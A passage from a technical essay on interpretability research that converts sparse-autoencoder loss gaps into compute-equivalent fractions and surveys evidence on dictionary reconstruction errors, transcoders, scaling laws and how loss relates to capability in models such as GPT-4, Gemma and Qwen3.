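The ratio $d/R$ compares the gap with the loss the original model could still have shed through more training. If it is 0.12, the intervention raised this avoidable part of the loss by 12 percent. What that is worth in compute depends heavily on the exponent:

| $\alpha$ | Rise in avoidable loss from halving the compute | Compute-equivalent fraction at $d/R = 0.12$ |
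|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 7.2% | 32% |
| 0.15 | 11% | 47% |

Halving compute raises loss less when $\alpha$ is smaller, so a 12 percent rise in loss corresponds to more than three halvings with $\alpha = 0.05$ but little more than one with $\alpha = 0.15$.

The formula can also convert a compute fraction back into a loss gap. A fraction of 10 percent corresponds to a $d/R$ of 0.12, 0.26 or 0.41 for the three exponents in the table. For GPT-4, the dictionary recovers 98.2 percent of the loss increase caused by zeroing the residual stream, so the remaining gap is 1.8 percent of that increase. Zeroing must therefore have raised the loss by about 7, 14 or 23 times $R$. If $R$ were half a nat, that would be 3.4, 7.2 or 11.5 nats. All three increases are plausible, so the two published figures are consistent with each other, but they don't determine which exponent is right. The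 paper's main text gives neither the exponent nor the curve behind the 10 percent.

Performing like a model trained with 10 percent of the compute is much worse than performing like one trained with 10 percent less compute. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a model trained with 90 percent of the compute has only 0.5 percent more avoidable loss than the original. The dictionary's gap would be about 23 times as large.

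### How much the fitted curve matters

Fitting a curve to a handful of models leaves the floor uncertain, and $R$ depends on the floor. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.00 nats and an intervention raises it by 0.06. A floor of 1.50 gives an $R$ of 0.50 and a $d/R$ of 0.12, while a floor of 1.75 gives an $R$ of 0.25 and a $d/R$ of 0.24. With $\alpha$ held at 0.10, this change in the estimated floor alone lowers the fraction from 32 to 12 percent.

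Fortunately, errors in the floor and the exponent tend to offset each other when both come from the same fit. For small gaps, the formula is approximately

$$\ln\frac{C'}{C_0} \approx -\frac{d}{\alpha R},$$

and the product $\alpha R$ is the steepness of the curve at the original model, that is, how fast the loss falls as the logarithm of compute rises. Measurements near the original model determine this steepness fairly well even if they can't locate the floor. Here are three invented curves that all pass through 2.00 nats with a steepness of 0.05:

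| Floor | $R$ | $\alpha$ | Fraction at a gap of 0.06 | Fraction at a gap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.025 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 32% | 0.9% |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34% | 1.9% |

The choice of curve hardly affects the answer for the small gap but changes it almost fivefold for the large one. One therefore shouldn't take an exponent from one publication and a floor from another, since this loses the protection of a joint fit. The conversion is also less certain for large losses of performance, which a strict selection test is likely to produce, than for small ones.

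An experimenter with enough smaller models can plot their losses against training compute and read the fraction off the plot, without assuming a value for the floor. The altered model is worse than the original, so an unaltered model with the same loss would take less compute to train than the original did. Even a single smaller model would help decide between the three curves above, which predict losses of 2.24, 2.29 and 2.38 nats at 1 percent of the original compute.

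The curve and the gap must be measured on the same text, with the same tokenizer and context length. Code is more predictable than prose, and a different tokenizer changes how much text each token covers, which changes the loss per token. Context length matters especially for GPT-4's 10 percent, which was measured on 64-token contexts. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, since such contexts may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior. A model's ability to keep track of a long argument or a large program contributes very little to its loss on 64-token passages, so the fraction could be higher or lower on long documents.

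What counts as "an ordinary model" also changes over time. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that outside estimates had been far higher and that better algorithms had outpaced the growth in raw compute. Suppose a new training method reaches any given loss with a fifth of the compute. Measured against models trained with it, the original would get a fraction of 20 percent even with nothing deleted. The comparison models should therefore be trained with the same method as the original. A useful check is that a gap of zero gives a fraction of 100 percent.

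Converting a gap into months of progress would be even less stable. METR, which evaluates AI systems, analyzed OpenAI's published losses. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that. A gap of 0.022 on that dataset would have equaled a year of progress under the old trend and about seven weeks under the new one.

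### Smaller models or earlier checkpoints

The best comparison is with a set of smaller models, each trained from scratch to the end of its own schedule. Gao and colleagues had a close to ideal set, a series of models of increasing size with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Few outsiders have a similar series. Many open model families include smaller models, but developers often train all sizes on the same number of tokens. The small models are then trained on far more text relative to their size than the large ones, so a curve through their losses doesn't show the lowest loss achievable with each amount of compute.

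An easier method is to compare the altered model with earlier checkpoints of the original model, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. The experimenter measures each checkpoint's loss and looks for the one whose loss matches the altered model's. Because the model's size is fixed, each training token takes the same amount of compute, so a match 30 percent of the way through training corresponds to 30 percent of the original training compute. The checkpoints share the original model's tokenizer, architecture and training data. The method requires published checkpoints but no formula, and researchers have applied it to Pythia, a family of open models with many checkpoints.

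This method's main weakness is that a checkpoint from the middle of a training run has a higher loss than a model whose whole schedule was planned for the same amount of compute. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, toward zero by the end of training. This reduction, called annealing, lowers the loss because the weights settle instead of jumping around a good solution, and a mid-run checkpoint has not yet gone through it.

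This makes interventions look less harmful than they are. Suppose the altered model has a loss of 2.10 nats, and a fully annealed model reaches that loss with 20 percent of the original compute. The checkpoint at 20 percent of the original run might still be at 2.16 nats, and the run might not reach 2.10 until 45 percent. The checkpoint method would then give 45 percent, while comparison with fully annealed models gives 20. The effect on small gaps is greatest when the annealing happens late. If the last tenth of training lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, every intervention that raises the loss by less than 0.05 nats gets a fraction above 90 percent.

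The other difference is model size. A checkpoint at 10 percent of the run is a full-size model trained on a tenth of the data. With the same compute, a developer would do better to train a smaller model on more text. If the original model's size and data were sensibly balanced, this also raises the checkpoint fraction. The effect is less clear for a small model trained on an enormous amount of text, since its early checkpoints may be better balanced than the finished model.

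Some evidence suggests that the choice between these yardsticks matters less for behavior than for compute. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues compared intermediate checkpoints of OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the same perplexity. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so equal perplexity means equal loss.) Perplexity predicted how well the models did on 74 multiple-choice tasks with examples in the prompt, regardless of model size, and was a better predictor than size or training compute. A small model late in training and a large one early in training may therefore behave similarly if their losses match, even though they were trained with very different amounts of compute.

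### The 2024 objections

Before the GPT-4 result came out, Leo Gao suggested the compute measure in an online discussion of Gated SAEs, a dictionary design in which one part of the encoder selects the active latents and another sets their strengths. Its developers had reported loss recovered against zero ablation. Gao asked why zero was the right baseline, since zero ablation completely destroyed the loss in his experiments. He guessed that GPT-2 would probably recover 90 percent of GPT-4's loss on this measure, though it obviously has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. He thought a more natural measure was how much less compute one would need to train a model as good as the altered one.

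None of the researchers defended zero ablation strongly. One called it sketchy and preferred mean ablation, especially in the residual stream, but thought, correctly for the reason given above, that the baseline made no difference to their own comparison of Gated and ordinary SAEs. Another said they had used zero ablation mainly to stay consistent with Anthropic's earlier work, and also because mean ablation requires choosing which text to average over. An updated version of their paper would soon include the raw losses so that anyone could rescale them.

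They had two doubts about the replacement. Scaling curves take a lot of work to make precise enough, and nobody can compute the measure from a dictionary and its model alone because it also requires information about smaller language models. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one and that many families already include them. This answer is convincing for a company that trains its own series, but less so for a researcher with one open model, for whom a rough checkpoint comparison may be the only practical option. The sensitivity to $\alpha$ also shows that the worry about precision was serious.

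The other objection was that fractions may not be comparable between parts of the model. Splicing a dictionary into an attention layer's output hardly affects the loss, splicing one into a feedforward layer affects it more, and splicing one into the residual stream affects it most. A fraction of 95 percent at an attention layer might therefore reflect a worse dictionary than 50 percent in the residual stream. Gao answered that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because different parts of a model carry different amounts of important information. The objector conceded this and noted that one could also rescale the compute measure, to something like "compute efficiency recovered".

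The discussion left that quantity undefined, but a simple version would be

$$\frac{f_{\text{splice}} - f_{\text{zero}}}{1 - f_{\text{zero}}},$$

where $f_{\text{splice}}$ and $f_{\text{zero}}$ are the compute-equivalent fractions with the reconstruction in place and with the site zeroed. If zeroing an attention layer leaves a fraction of 80 percent and splicing gives 95, the score is 75 percent. In the residual stream, zeroing leaves a model worth practically no compute, so $f_{\text{zero}}$ is about 0 and the score is just $f_{\text{splice}}$. GPT-4's dictionary would still get 10 percent. Zero ablation does much less damage as a baseline here than in loss recovered, because a catastrophic loss of 12 nats and a merely terrible one of 8 both convert to almost nothing.

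### From loss to capability

Even if the conversion is perfect, and an altered model has the same loss as one trained with 10 percent of the compute, the two models may not be equally capable. Researchers outside interpretability have been arguing about a version of whether this is so.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the strongest recent case for loss as a measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text. He proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress across companies, and as one basis for limits that they would agree not to cross until they understand their models better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, recounts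 that OpenAI's own losses fell from about 0.99 to below 0.8 as its models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematics problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. Together with the OPT results, this is good evidence that ordinary models with lower loss are generally more capable.

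The correlation between loss and capability, though, comes from models that all reached their loss by gradient descent on text. It may not hold for an altered model, which has been damaged at one layer and doesn't lie on any training curve.

Loss can rise without much harm to what the model can do. Take a token with two possible continuations, where the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. If an intervention halves all the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, the correct continuation drops to 0.75 and the loss on that token rises by 0.18 nats. The model still ranks the correct continuation first, so a user who always takes the most likely token would see no change. An experimenter can test for this drop in confidence by multiplying the altered model's scores by one fitted constant before measuring the loss. If most of the gap disappears, the original gap overstated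 the damage.

Accuracy can also fall while the loss on the correct answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and the best wrong answer 0.25. If an intervention raises that wrong answer to 0.35 by taking probability from the other wrong options, the loss on the correct answer doesn't change, but the model now gets the question wrong.

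Average loss also conceals which abilities are missing. Eric Michaud and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), suggest that models learn knowledge and skills in discrete units, roughly in order of how often they are useful. Say that the share of tokens on which skill number $k$ helps is proportional to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$, and that each skill saves the same amount of loss wherever it helps. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills then has an avoidable loss proportional to

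$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\beta)} \approx \frac{n^{-\beta}}{\beta}.$$

This is a smooth power law, even though the model either has each skill or lacks it. If $n$ grows as a power of compute, the loss follows the same kind of curve as in the conversion formula. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this in an artificial problem with many separate subtasks. Their evidence for language models is more indirect, and real skills are surely less clear-cut, but the picture helps in thinking about what a loss gap contains.

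If a skill helps on one token in a thousand and lowers the loss by 5 nats each time, losing it completely adds only 0.005 nats to the average loss. On the middle curve from the earlier example, with $R = 0.50$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, the compute-equivalent fraction is still 91 percent. A gap of 0.06 nats gives a fraction of 32 percent, whether the model has lost twelve such skills and is otherwise unchanged or is slightly worse on every token.

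In this picture, a smaller model lacks the skills that are needed most rarely. A dictionary with too few latents might plausibly lose much the same skills, since Bricken and colleagues expected dictionaries to struggle with the long tail of rare features. That would make the smaller model a fair comparison for splicing. A selection test, however, deletes latents that lack a good label. Some of these may be common and useful, such as a latent that helps the model track sentence structure in a way nobody has managed to describe. The altered model could then fail at things that every ordinary model of equal loss does easily, while keeping rare knowledge that no such model has. Comparing the two models' losses by type of token would reveal this, and it takes almost no extra work once both models are available.

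None of this lets us predict which abilities a given rise in loss will remove, and nobody has managed that even for ordinary models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

After pretraining, today's chat and reasoning models practice tasks such as writing code and solving problems, and get rewards for doing well. Pretraining loss is measured before this stage, so it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this a central objection to Pachocki's proposal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining,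 but sees drawbacks in using it as a basis for limits.

His evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
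| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three differ by at most 0.002 in loss but by up to 22 points in score. The research group Epoch AI found that the frontier score on its own version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The step from GPT-4o to o3 therefore equals about a year and a half of frontier progress, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score.

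Some of this flatness could come from the measurements. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits its held-out dataset is small. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. But Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Two companies with different data and tokenizers would be unlikely to run into the same artifact.

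Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. This works for competently trained models, because a low loss guarantees a certain level of skill and reinforcement learning adds to it. It is less reassuring for a dictionary experiment on a model like o3, because an intervention could remove much of what reinforcement learning added while leaving the loss on ordinary text nearly unchanged. Those abilities matter for few of the tokens in a web page or a novel. The estimated fraction of pretraining compute would then be close to 100 percent even though the model had lost much of its value.

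Long chains of reasoning make the problem worse. Suppose a solution has 2,000 steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake. A model that never catches its mistakes would succeed 82 percent of the time. An intervention that raises the chance to five in 10,000 would cut the success rate to 37 percent, though the average loss per token may barely move. Real models catch some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but an altered model may catch fewer. Pretraining loss is a reasonable summary of what a base model can do, including the small ones used in most dictionary research. For a reasoning model, an experimenter would have to run the altered model on the tasks themselves and compare it with smaller models trained with the same reinforcement learning.

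## How much is lost when every latent is kept and only the error term is dropped?

If every latent in a dictionary had a good label, the selection test would delete only the error term. The loss gap would then equal the gap from splicing in the full reconstruction, a much easier experiment that needs no labels. Splicing therefore gives a good estimate of the best result that a labeled subset of the same dictionary could reach. For example, the dictionary that reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of its compute would reduce it just as much if every latent had a perfect label.

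This isn't a strict bound, however. The full set of latents is one of the subsets that a test could keep, so the best subset $S$ satisfies

$$\min_S L(S) \le L(\text{all latents}),$$

and a smaller set may have a lower loss than the full one. This could happen if some latents fire where they shouldn't and mislead the later layers. Removing part of an activation can even improve on the intact model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, took dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B and spliced them into the chat version of the same model. On the users' side of conversations, the loss sometimes fell. Their explanation is that chat training teaches a model to write good replies and gives it no reason to predict what users will type. On ordinary text such improvements are probably rare, and an unlabeled latent is more likely to help than to hurt.

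### Loss gaps at a single site

Bricken and colleagues' larger 2023 dictionary recovered more of the loss than their main one, but it was also trained with a lower sparsity penalty, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Their one-layer model was an easy case because it had no later layers to amplify the dictionary's errors.

Gemma Scope extended the measurement to models that people used in practice. It contains more than 400 dictionaries, most of them in several versions with different sparsity, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues measured the loss gap on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each, leaving out special tokens. At a given sparsity, the gap was consistently larger in the residual stream than at the outputs of attention and feedforward layers, even though the dictionaries missed about the same share of the variance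 at all three sites.

A dictionary for one feedforward layer's output introduces less error than a dictionary for the residual stream, because one layer adds only a little to the stream. If the layer's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream vector, its squared length is a hundredth of the stream's. A dictionary that misses 20 percent of the output's variance then introduces an error of about 0.2 percent of the stream's squared length. A residual stream dictionary that misses 20 percent introduces an error a hundred times larger, which affects the input to all later layers.

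*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) released them on December 19. The dictionaries have between 16,000 and a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active per token. The residual stream again had the largest loss gaps. In Gemma 3 1B, wider dictionaries and those with more active latents had smaller gaps, while the automated label scores hardly changed. This is encouraging because it suggests that a dictionary can reduce its error term without adding latents that nobody can label. However, with more active latents, a person who wants to understand one token may have to read 150 labels instead of 10.

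*MetaSAEs* is a useful source for gaps in nats because it also gives the original losses. Another is *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025), which reports that adapting Gemma 2 models to their Gemma Scope dictionaries closed 30 to 55 percent of each gap and left between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. Before adaptation, the smallest gap must therefore have been about 0.01 or 0.02 nats, and the largest between 0.24 and 0.38.

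| Source | Model and site | Latents | Active per token | Gap from splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model, feedforward layer | 4,096 | varies | 21% of the rise from zeroing the layer |
| Bricken and colleagues | Same | 131,072 | varies | 5.5% of the rise from zeroing the layer |
| *MetaSAEs* | GPT-2 large, residual stream at layer 20 of 36 | 20,480 | 64 | 0.087 nats on a loss of 3.47 |
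| *MetaSAEs* | Gemma 2 9B, residual stream at layer 23 of 42 | 65,536 | 100 | 0.160 nats on a loss of 7.12 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2 models, residual stream, many dictionaries | 16,000 and up | various | roughly 0.01 to 0.4 nats (inferred) |

The second *MetaSAEs* row deserves little weight. A loss of 7.12 nats is about twice that of GPT-2 large on the same kind of text and far too high for a working model of Gemma's size, so there was probably a problem with how the model received its input. *MetaSAEs* also describes a second dictionary for GPT-2 large, trained with a penalty that discourages latents from blending several concepts. Its mean label score was 7.6 percent higher than that of the dictionary in the first row, but its gap was 3.1 percent of the original loss instead of 2.5. The dictionary with the smallest splicing gap may therefore not be the best one for a selection test,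 which also needs good labels.

Gaps also depend on position in the text. Midway through the layers of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error is close to zero at the first few tokens and then rises rapidly. In the residual stream, it keeps rising before leveling off. The loss gap is noisier but also seems slightly smaller at the start, so testing on very short contexts may make a dictionary look a little better than it is.

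The same test has given mixed results for transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders for GPT-2 small did no more damage than SAEs on the feedforward layer's output. In Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders did more damage than those SAEs at equal sparsity. They list several possible causes, including that transcoders scale less well to modern architectures and that one of the two teams made an implementation error.

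### What the error term contains

An error term could be noise that no method would ever explain, or it could consist of perfectly good concepts that the dictionary had no room for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to tell some of it apart. They fitted the linear map $B$ (with a constant, omitted here) that best predicts the error term from the original activation, and wrote

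$$e = Bx + n,$$

where $Bx$ is the linear error and $n$, whatever the map fails to predict, is the nonlinear error.

This split might be meaningful because missing latents and encoder mistakes produce different kinds of error. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for some unit direction $u$ that is perpendicular to all the directions it does have. The reconstruction then lacks the vector $(u \cdot x)\,u$, which is a linear function of $x$, so a missing concept tends to show up in the linear error. If the encoder instead leaves a latent at zero because its score narrowly missed a threshold, or activates one because its direction overlaps with that of another concept, the resulting error switches on and off with the threshold, so no linear map can reproduce it.

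Engels and colleagues used 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, since those are easier to reconstruct. They fitted the maps on 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 or so activations and tested on the rest, using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the dictionary, the linear map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error vector, and 70 to 95 percent of the variance of its squared length. The map appears to do more than correct for reconstructions that are too short, as Gemma Scope's are by about 10 percent. If it did only that, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, but the cosine between them was only around 0.5.

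In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less linear error, as one would expect if the added latents were picking up missing concepts. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant over a wide range of sizes, though it fell somewhat at other layers. A new dictionary trained on the nonlinear part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary left 59 percent of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for a dictionary trained on the linear part, and the labels for its latents were about 5 percentage points less accurate. The difference is modest. It seems at least as important that both figures are so high, because a second dictionary trained on the first one's error would miss more than half of it.

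Engels and colleagues then measured how each part affects the model's predictions by splicing in the reconstruction plus only the linear error, and then the reconstruction plus only the nonlinear error, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part closed a share of the loss gap roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part may have closed slightly more than that. Dropping the nonlinear error therefore hurts the model's predictions too. The linear error is not interpretable just because restoring it reduces the loss. The map $B$ takes the whole activation as input and mixes all its entries, so adding $Bx$ back gives the model information that passed through no latent and has no label.

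The errors are also concentrated on particular tokens. The size of a small dictionary's error on a token is a good predictor of a much larger dictionary's error on the same token, so using a larger dictionary mostly shrinks the errors without moving them to other tokens. This suggests that dropping the error term in a selection test will hurt performance on much the same parts of a text whichever dictionary one uses.

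Two attempts to shrink the nonlinear error had limited success. The first kept the dictionary's directions but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents on each token. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a poor encoder can't be the main cause. The second predicted the error from the reconstructions at the preceding attention and feedforward layers and the preceding point in the residual stream. Each reconstruction explained 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error.

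### Are dictionary errors worse than random ones?

Wes Gurnee's early paper *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024) found that reconstructions in GPT-2 small raised the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same length, depending on the layer. If dictionary errors are unusually harmful for their size, dictionaries might systematically miss what most affects the model's output.

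Two follow-ups, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim, questioned the choice of random points. According to Engels and colleagues, the gap disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations instead of in a random direction.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an activation has 768 dimensions but the later layers respond to only 77 of them, and the loss rises in proportion to the squared length of the error within those 77. An error in a random direction has about 10 percent of its squared length there. Real activations differ mainly in ways that the model uses, so the difference between two of them might have 30 percent of its squared length there. A dictionary error that also has 30 percent there would raise the loss three times as much as a random error of the same length, and as much as an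 equally long error along the difference between two real activations.

So dictionary errors are probably not pathological in Gurnee's sense. But if they hurt performance about as much as real differences between activations do, they contain the kind of variation the model relies on, which is a problem for running the model without them.

### Replacing many layers at once

A dictionary at one site leaves every other layer intact. Running a whole model on latents would require dictionaries throughout, and the loss grows quickly as they are added. Chen and colleagues spliced published dictionaries, each with 131,072 latents and 50 active per token, into the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. The loss was somewhat above 2.45 nats with one dictionary, 3.55 with three (at layers 10, 20 and 30), and 7.83 with seven (at every fourth layer from 4 to 28). A set of five had an even higher loss of almost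 10 nats, which is worse than a model would do if it ignored the context and only knew how common each token is.

The errors compound because each dictionary learned to reconstruct activations from the intact model. The second dictionary instead receives activations computed from the first one's reconstruction, which contain errors that were absent from its training data. It adds its own errors, so the third dictionary's input is even less like the activations it was trained on. This is why Marks and colleagues, who used dictionaries throughout a small model, kept the error terms in most of their experiments.

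Transcoders have an easier task because they replace only the feedforward layers and leave the residual stream to carry everything else. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced every feedforward layer with a cross-layer transcoder and kept the original attention layers. With the largest transcoder trained for an 18-layer model, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts.

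Fifty percent agreement is much better than Chen and colleagues got with residual stream dictionaries, which seem to preserve almost none of the model's performance. But a model that disagrees with the original on half of the tokens would soon produce a different text if it had to write one.

To draw a circuit diagram for a prompt, researchers in this line of work add the error terms back to the altered model as extra nodes, one for each layer and token, so that the diagram reproduces the original model's output exactly. They then estimate how much influence flows through latents and how much through errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for all 36 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The paper's best transcoder has 32,768 latents per layer, or about 1.2 million in total, of which 360 are active on each token. On average, it leaves 27 percent of the variance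 of the feedforward outputs unexplained, excluding tokens with extreme activations, nearly all of which are at the start of a text.

*Circuit Tracing* reports two scores. The completeness score, 0.902, is the average share of a node's direct input that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score, 0.617, is the share of influence on the final prediction that travels from the prompt without passing through an error node. The replacement score is lower because influence usually passes through several nodes. If each step loses a tenth to errors, $0.9^5$, or about 59 percent, remains after five steps.

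Both scores come from a linear approximation of how nodes affect one another, computed with the error terms in place on 100 prompts that Qwen3-8B answers correctly. They don't measure performance, so a replacement score of 0.617 doesn't mean that the model would keep 62 percent of its ability without the error terms. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a higher score. One competing transcoder left 32 percent of the variance unexplained and another left 28 percent, but the first, which had more active latents, had the higher replacement score (0.589 versus 0.577).

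The middle layers are also harder to reconstruct from a few latents than the rest. When each layer had to use 10 active latents, the unexplained variance was 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers and over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Zhuo and colleagues let the layers share a single budget instead, which moved more latents to the middle of the network but reduced the error in those five layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

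### Benchmark scores and specialist text

Average loss may not reveal what a user would notice, so some researchers have given altered models ordinary tests. Anders and Bloom did this in 2024 with standard language benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report accuracy for three sizes of Gemma 2 with a single dictionary spliced in. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Since both offer four options, guessing gives 25 percent, and the fairest measure is how much of the accuracy above 25 percent remains:

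| Model | Test | Original | Dictionary spliced in | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 49.3% | 44.2% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 70.0% | 64.2% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 72.1% | 70.9% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HellaSwag | 55.0% | 50.9% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | HellaSwag | 61.2% | 58.3% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 27B | HellaSwag | 65.3% | 61.0% | 89% |

These losses are noticeable but far from catastrophic. On MMLU, the 9B model with its dictionary still easily beats the intact 2B model. The MMLU losses shrink as the models get larger, but HellaSwag doesn't show the same steady improvement, and the three models' dictionaries are not equivalent, so these results don't establish that dictionaries do less harm in larger models. MMLU and HellaSwag require only a choice between given answers. On a third benchmark, TruthfulQA, most of the scores rate answers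 that the model writes itself, and most of the differences there were too small to distinguish from noise. A long piece of writing would be a harder test because mistakes would have more chances to build up.

The loss gap also depends on the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues measured it on different parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. The gap was smallest on a set of generated mathematics problems, perhaps because the problems are so formulaic, and largest on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. The dictionaries were trained on mostly English text. A dictionary's average gap on English web pages can therefore be a poor guide to its gap on other kinds of text.

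Missing latents are a particular concern for safety work, where the interesting behavior is often rare in the training text. Chen and colleagues mention a dictionary trained on chat data that had a latent for refusing requests, while one trained on the Pile did not. Leaving out such a latent would barely change the average loss. But dictionaries don't always need retraining for a new kind of text. On replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries trained on the base model raised the loss by almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat model itself.

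### Dictionaries built from known concepts

The gap could mean that activations don't break down into nameable parts, or only that current training methods fail to find those parts. Researchers can test this by building a dictionary by hand for a task simple enough that they already know the relevant concepts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did so in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using GPT-2 small and the task of working out which of two people received something. Earlier work had established that the model represents who the two people are and the order in which their names appear.

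For each value of each concept, such as "the recipient is Mary", the researchers averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. Each resulting direction has a label that is correct by construction. They reconstructed an activation by adding the directions for the values that apply to the prompt. These supervised dictionaries approximated the model's computation on the task very well. The researchers could also use them to edit one concept at a time, for example to make the model act as if the recipient were someone else.

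SAEs trained on the same activations, or on general web text, had interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model. Makelov and colleagues noticed two recurring problems. The SAEs could fail to capture a concept that mattered for the answer when another concept had slightly larger activations, because training rewards reconstructing whatever is large. They could also split a concept with only two values into many latents that were harder to interpret.

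This is good evidence that, for this task, most of what SAEs miss can be named. It doesn't justify the same conclusion about the whole gap on ordinary text, because the prompts all followed a few templates. A handful of concepts covered nearly everything that varied between them, and nobody has a similar list for a web page or a novel.

### Larger dictionaries

The obvious way to shrink the error term is to train a bigger dictionary. This does not change the original model, so a smaller error term means the dictionary explains that model better, as long as the new latents are understandable.

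Using more latents reduces the error steadily but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained variance of their transcoders was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of latents per layer, and to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number active per layer. Doubling the latents thus removes about 11 percent of the error, and doubling the number active removes about 9 percent. At this rate, halving the error would take $2^{1/0.16}$, or about 76, times as many latents, and reducing it from 27 percent to 1 percent would take almost 900 million times as many, about $10^{15}$ in total. Raising the number of active latents could also halve the error, but it would take around 2,000 per layer instead of 10, and the description of a token would hardly be sparse anymore.

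Even this may be optimistic, because a pure power law eventually reaches zero. Zhuo and colleagues varied each quantity only fourfold, which is too narrow a range to show whether the curve flattens out. As Engels and colleagues point out, Gao and colleagues had fitted a larger set of dictionaries and needed an extra constant,

$$\text{error}(m) = c + A\,m^{-\gamma},$$

where $c$ is the error that would remain with infinitely many latents at the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues guessed that this floor comes from a part of the activation with denser structure, such as random noise, that no sparse combination of directions can capture. The constant nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers fits with a floor, though Engels and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that some linear error would also remain in very wide dictionaries.

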